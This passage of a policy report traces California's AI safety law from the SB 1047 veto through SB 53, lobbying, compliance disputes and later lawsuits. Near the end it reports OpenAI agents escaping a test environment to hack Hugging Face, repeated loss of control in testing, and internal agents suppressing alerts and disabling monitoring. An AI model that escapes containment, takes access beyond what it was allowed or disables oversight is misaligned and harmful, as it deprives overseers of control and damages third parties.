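Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. After its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited such gaps by calling for more research whenever regulation came close. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 authors, including Li, had not disclosed ties to companies that AI regulation might affect.

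They propose passing laws that produce evidence. They separate "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how developers do it. Thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, they argue, but it strengthens the case for process rules such as risk assessments and incident reports.

Most of SB 1047 was process regulation in this sense. Its published protocols, outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections resemble items on Casper and colleagues' list of 15 recommended measures. But its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive, and Newsom had to sign or veto the whole bill. Casper and colleagues' argument therefore supports most of the bill but doesn't show that he should have signed it.

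They also don't quite do justice to his position, because they quote his call for "empirical evidence and science" but leave out his agreement that the state must act before a catastrophe. The weakness in his message was that he never said what evidence would have satisfied him, and an undefined demand can delay a law indefinitely.

Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, give another reason to think the bill was less drastic than Newsom implied. Negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care, and the amended bill mostly spelled out what that involved. After the veto, companies still had this duty, but they had to judge for themselves what it required, and courts would decide afterwards whether they had been right.

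### The lobbying money

Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, more than any other company or group, according to CalMatters (2024). This total is weak evidence about lobbying on SB 1047, because $9.75 million of it went to two organisations, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the California Taxpayers Association, which advertised against bills that would have made technology platforms pay for journalism.

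That leaves roughly $1 million for everything else, including more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several state agencies. This is still over three times Google's average quarterly spending in the first half of the year, so its other lobbying probably grew too. Outsiders can't tell how much of the $1 million concerned SB 1047, because California requires companies to report only a quarterly total, not spending on each bill, according to a second CalMatters report (2024). Meta spent nearly $366,000 on all its California lobbying in the same quarter.

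Wiener had reason to blame Google, but he told CalMatters that its effort on his bill "was not a tidal wave of activity" and took place mostly online. On 13 September, Google gave $107,500 to 40 elected officials, but Newsom was not among them. The recipients were the lieutenant governor and 39 legislators, who had already voted on the bill.

### Newsom's friends and donors

Personal access to Newsom may have mattered more than spending. Jason Kinney, the lobbyist a16z hired, was "one of the few folks inside Gavin Newsom's inner circle", according to Capitol Weekly's *Top 100* (2024), a ranking of influential people in Sacramento. He co-founded Axiom Advisors, which was among the state's highest-earning lobbying firms.

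Ron Conway, a billionaire investor, also opposed the bill. He gave more than $100,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021, and Alexander credits him with rallying the technology industry behind the governor. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reports that Conway lobbied hard against SB 1047 and treats such ties as the explanation for the veto. A later profile in Capitol Weekly's *Top 100* says Newsom listens to Conway "on all things tech", but that Conway's effect on the AI bills then before the legislature was unknown. Conway had also supported Wiener, and he had invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which took different views of the bill.

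These ties show that opponents could reach the governor. None of the accounts reports what Kinney or Conway told him, or that he changed his mind afterwards.

Luther Lowe of Y Combinator claimed some credit for the veto, telling Bloomberg, "I like to think we had a big impact." Bloomberg noted that Newsom's veto message included many of the concerns that founders had raised at Lowe's July event, such as the bill's lack of flexibility. Nichole Rocha, a technology policy advocate who followed the bill, also thought the campaign was unusually influential, because start-ups seldom join such fights. But Lowe's job is to win these fights, which gives him a reason to claim influence, and many other opponents had made the same complaints. Start-ups are also unlikely to have wanted Newsom to make his most prominent argument, that small models may be dangerous.

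Newsom had also voiced his doubts before Y Combinator asked him for a veto on 26 September. On 17 September, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce and godfather to Newsom's oldest child, interviewed him at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reported him saying that California dominated AI and "I don't want to lose that", and that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical. He feared a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to Fortune (2024). Opponents had used the phrase "chilling effect" since June. The phrase is common, but this is the clearest echo of their campaign in anything Newsom said. He left the open-source argument out of his veto message.

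Newsom also seemed undecided. Days before the veto, he told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". Taken literally, this remark is the best evidence that lobbying could have swayed his decision, but it might equally have been a joke about how many people were calling him.

### Conviction, money and ambition

Newsom's record suggests he might have vetoed the bill without much persuasion. He had vetoed a similar bill on driverless trucks in 2023. In 2024 he also rejected a privacy bill that the state's privacy agency had co-sponsored, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. Adam Kovacevich, head of the industry group Chamber of Progress, predicted the SB 1047 veto from Newsom's known views. He told Pluribus News that the governor saw technology as the "crown jewel" of the state's economy (*AI advocacy signals new tech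 industry lobbying chapter in California*).

In October 2025 Newsom vetoed another prominent AI bill, AB 1064, which would have regulated how children interact with generative AI. R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* welcomed that veto but criticized the other AI rules he had just signed. AB 1064 covered a particular use of AI by vulnerable people, which is close to the approach he had said SB 1047 lacked. A general reluctance to restrict AI products explains both vetoes better than his stated preference for regulating how AI is used.

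Newsom did not always side with the industry. In 2024 he signed a law limiting "addictive" social media feeds for children, which the trade groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice had opposed. In 2022 he signed a children's online privacy law, and he was angry when NetChoice sued to block it.

Presidential ambition is a popular explanation for the veto but hard to test. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for anyone planning a White House run (White and Korte, 2024, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*). But polls showed that most Californians supported the bill, so ambition explains the veto only if Newsom cared more about donors than voters, or assumed that few voters would remember the veto. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave KQED a less calculating explanation,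 that officials who could not judge the technical claims themselves may have heard so many warnings from the industry that a veto seemed safer. If so, the lobbying worked by making Newsom uncertain, whether or not he believed the warnings.

The industry also had influence that did not depend on lobbying. California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and the technology industry's booms and busts had recently taken the state from an enormous surplus to a large deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill opposed by the industry that caused the sharpest swings in that revenue.

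## What did the working group and SB 53 keep from the vetoed bill?

SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's disclosure rules and dropped the rules that would have limited what developers could do. Developers of the largest models must now tell the public how they manage catastrophic risk, but California sets no standard for how well they manage it. Wiener wrote both bills. In the time between them, a group of experts that Newsom had announced on the day of the veto published a report.

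### The working group

Three academics led the group. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford had publicly opposed SB 1047. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Jennifer Chayes was dean of the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley. The California Governor's Office (2025) described their task as an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, close to the phrase Newsom had used in his veto message without defining it.

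The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued its final report on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any particular bill. Rishi Bommasani, the first author, had earlier argued, along with Li and others, that governments needed strong evidence before adopting drastic policies. But the report did much to support the case for regulation. It found that, even since the March draft, evidence had grown that models could help novices make weapons of mass destruction and that developers could lose control of their models.

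The working group advised the state to make developers disclose more about their safety practices and pre-release tests. It also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers, evaluations by outsiders, and a system for reporting harmful incidents to the government once models were in use.

Part of the argument came from the history of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which had known more about the harm their products did than they told the public. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that a government should use an industry's expertise but have someone independent check its safety claims, an approach they called "trust but verify". Casper and colleagues had used the same history to argue against waiting for more evidence, so by mid-2025 the two academic camps largely agreed on disclosure.

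The working group considered training compute the best available measure of a model's cost for setting thresholds, but advised lawmakers to combine it with other measures for most purposes. It was wary of thresholds based on general measures of a developer's size, because some leading AI developers were small by ordinary standards.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It has no cost threshold, so it would still apply if cheaper chips cut the price of such a training run to $69 million, whereas SB 1047 would not have.

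SB 53 protects smaller companies with a revenue test. Its heaviest duties fall only on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside assessors and how they protect unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

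A company decides what goes into its framework but must then follow it. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

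"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

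Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses. But all frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

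The two bills compare as follows:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing | More than 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Liability | For failing to take reasonable care, or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk | For failing to publish or follow a framework, failing to report, or misleading the public |
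| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Audits | Every year, by an outside auditor | None |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
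| CalCompute | Consortium to plan it, if funded | Consortium to plan it, if funded |

The maximum penalty is small for the companies it applies to. For a developer that only just qualifies as large, it would be 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a violation. Only the Attorney General can sue.

SB 53 also does much less than the working group advised to verify what companies say. Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing as key instruments of transparency. The legislature copied their sentence into the findings at the start of SB 53 but left out third-party evaluations. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but a company that hardly uses them can say so. The legislature also wrote in the findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". SB 53 does not make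 this a duty, although ordinary negligence law still applies.

### Does SB 53 meet Newsom's objections?

Like SB 1047, SB 53 leaves out small models, an omission Newsom had criticized. It also exempts some developers of very large models from its main duties. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could train the world's most capable model without having to publish a safety framework. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

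SB 53 also does not distinguish between high-risk and low-risk uses of a model, the lack of which was the veto message's second objection to SB 1047. It is harder to update than SB 1047 would have been. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

SB 53 does fit Newsom's demand for evidence, because it produces the published frameworks, incident reports and risk assessments that policymakers lacked in 2024. He could also reasonably argue, though he did not in 2024, that a badly placed threshold matters less when it triggers only disclosure than when it exposes a company to liability for its safety decisions.

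### How the bill passed

Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored SB 53, as they had SB 1047, this time with the Secure AI Project. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0. Legislators then weakened the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They removed the independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, took away the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models for internal use. The bill also overrode local rules on frontier models.

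Legislators made the bill stricter in at least one way. They lowered the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths, the figure in an earlier California State Assembly analysis, to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The committee's explanation is stronger evidence of the industry's influence than anything known about the veto, because the committee linked specific concessions to the industry's opposition. But Wiener also had his own reasons to concede, since he needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his previous bill.

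Anthropic, which had not endorsed SB 1047, supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it further, though the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cautioned that some groups might not have updated their positions to reflect the latest text.

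The other companies were milder about SB 53 than they had been about SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of its own rules. SB 53 allows a limited version of this, letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equally strict federal incident-reporting rule. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction. Andreessen Horowitz praised its provisions for start-ups but still objected to state rules on how companies develop models.

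The Senate approved the final text on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Its last vote on SB 1047 had been 30–9, so the much weaker SB 53 had won over hardly any senators. The important change was in how the governor's office dealt with Wiener, who had complained in 2024 that it did not engage with his bill and now thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation".

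Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In the California Governor's Office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), he said the law "strikes that balance" between safety and the industry's growth. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said in the same announcement that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. That is accurate about transparency but overstates what the law does on verification. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom, in his signing message, offered the law as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

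### Compliance in the first year

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published a framework in May that committed it to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to place the model in one of three tiers for each. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no tiers for any of them.

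OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under a separate internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and given Astra the highest risk rating for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project says that policy does not cover loss of control. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework. If OpenAI assessed the models for loss of control, it should have published a summary. If it did not assess them, it seems to have broken its own framework. The accusation comes from a campaign group, not the state.

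The dispute also exposes a weakness in SB 53. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini. A vague framework is harder to violate than one that promises specific tests, because a company can break the law by skipping a test it promised. SB 1047 would have limited this advantage through a comparison of each developer's protocol with those of its competitors. SB 53 leaves that comparison to outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* argues that such public assessments can show regulators where they need further rules.

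### The Hugging Face attack and the state's lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Politico.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has materialised. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. During the bill's passage, legislators narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm. SB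 1047 would have come closer to covering the attack, since a model's autonomous actions could have been reportable without any injury if they demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to seek changes to the law, which it had once opposed. OpenAI proposed defining an incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely matches the Hugging Face attack.

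Attorney General Rob Bonta had meanwhile opened an investigation. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September and said the department was also monitoring whether the wider industry was complying with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and obstructed the investigation. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

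California's suit against OpenAI does not appear to rely on SB 53. The front page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) summarizes the claims and lists none under SB 53. Bonta is asking for court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

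California's largest case against a frontier developer therefore rests on general laws that predate SB 53. This lends some support to the argument made in 2024 that existing law already covered dangerous conduct by AI companies. But Bonta sued after an attack, whereas SB 1047 was meant to make developers take precautions beforehand.

The public can't yet tell how well SB 53's confidential reporting works. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That sounds closer to the law's category for deceptive models, but incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary of them until 2027.

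### Other states, Washington and the elections

New York followed California in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. The act gives them 72 hours to report incidents, according to a survey of American state laws in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). SB 1047 had set the same deadline. Illinois adopted another part of the vetoed bill in July 2026, when it became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

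Opponents of these laws have also tried to override them at the federal level. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Such an order generally cannot override a state law without an act of Congress, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Transformer reports that none of the three main proposals on frontier AI before Congress in early December 2026 would override stronger state laws.

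The industry has also put money into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. Ron Conway, who had lobbied Newsom against SB 1047, also backed it. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta put $20 million into its own committee for state elections in California. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

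These sums are far larger than any known spending on lobbying over SB 1047, but they are an imperfect guide to what each company wants from the law. Brockman gave as an individual, and a year after Leading the Future's launch, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53.
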